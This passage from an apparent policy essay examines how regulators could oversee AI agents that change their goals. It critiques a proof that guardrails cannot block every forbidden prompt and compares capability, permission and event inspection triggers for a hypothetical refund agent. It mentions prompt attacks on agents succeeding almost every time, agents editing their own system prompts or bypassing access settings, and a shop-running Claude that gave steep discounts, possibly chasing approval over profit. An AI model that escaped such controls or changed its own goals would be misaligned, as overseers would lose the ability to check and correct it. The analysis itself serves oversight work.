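2. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs have a length of n or less, so for infinitely many forbidden prompts it is true that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than n.
3. Suppose the checker could prove this about some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that prompt, and output it.
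4. The search program's length grows only with the logarithm of n, so for a large enough n it is shorter than n. It would then have output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction.

The checker therefore can't prove every truth about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some forbidden prompt will always get past the guardrails, but this doesn't follow directly. The unprovable truth is about how long a program has to be to output the prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without that information. A filter that rejected every message would block every forbidden prompt, and so would a refund form that accepted only an order number and a reason from a menu. The conclusion is plausible for agents that accept free text, but the better evidence for it is a large public competition Vassilev cites, in which prompt attacks on agents succeeded almost every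 time.

One-off certification is still possible under the proof, which conflicts, at most, with a certificate that guarantees resistance to every possible prompt. A certificate that lists the tests an agent passed on a certain date stays true, though it becomes less useful as attackers find new methods. The proof also doesn't involve goal change and applies equally to an agent that never changes.

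It also does not show that continuous monitoring is sufficient. Vassilev counts drift detection and audit trails among the guardrails, so the theorem applies again after each update. He argues for updates on economic grounds, since defenders who search for weaknesses, fix them, and prepare to limit the damage can make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This is a good reason to give the refund agent's certificate an expiry date and to keep a daily cap on refunds.

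*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) treats self-modification as a computable operation on programs and argues that verifying whether safety survives such changes faces the same kind of impossibility as verifying a fixed system. Results like this concern methods that must work for every possible program. A regulator doesn't need such a method, because it can require the provider to block any edit that nobody knows how to check.

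### Enforcing each trigger against the refund agent

The capability, permission and event tests would lead to very different inspections.

| | Capability: the agent could change its goal | Permission: its access rights allow it | Event: it has changed its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Attempts by testers to make it do so | Settings and a trial edit | Baseline, notes and decisions on test claims |
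| Earliest inspection | Before release | Before release | After the change |
| Easiest way around it | Weak testing | A tool that bypasses the settings | No testing |
| What the regulator has to prove | That a change is possible | That the agent had access without approval | That a new goal explains the behaviour better than an error or attack |

An inspector could test the permission trigger by logging in with the refund agent's credentials and trying to edit its system prompt. If the edit succeeded and nobody had approved that access, the breach would be clear, and the provider could fix it the same day. A rule for memory would be harder to enforce. If it let the agent store notes freely, it would miss the note about receipts, so the regulator would have to require approval for any note that could affect a payment. A clerk could approve a few notes a day, but the shop would lose some of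 the benefit of an agent that learns by itself.

A capability inspection could find indirect ways for an agent to edit its prompt. But if testers found none, one might still exist, and a model update could make the result obsolete. Almost any agent with memory could qualify, so the regulator would also have to supervise many more agents than its staff could test.

The event trigger would lead to the longest disputes. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop for profit. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A regulator might argue that Claude had begun to pursue customers' approval instead of profit, while Gardhouse and colleagues treat the case as unreliable performance. The losses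 are consistent with both explanations.

The refund agent's provider could raise the same defence, and an authority with a few technical staff might spend months trying to refute it. The authority could fine the provider much more quickly for a missing baseline, deleted logs, or continued use of the agent after a failed test, because it could prove any of these without establishing what the agent was trying to do.
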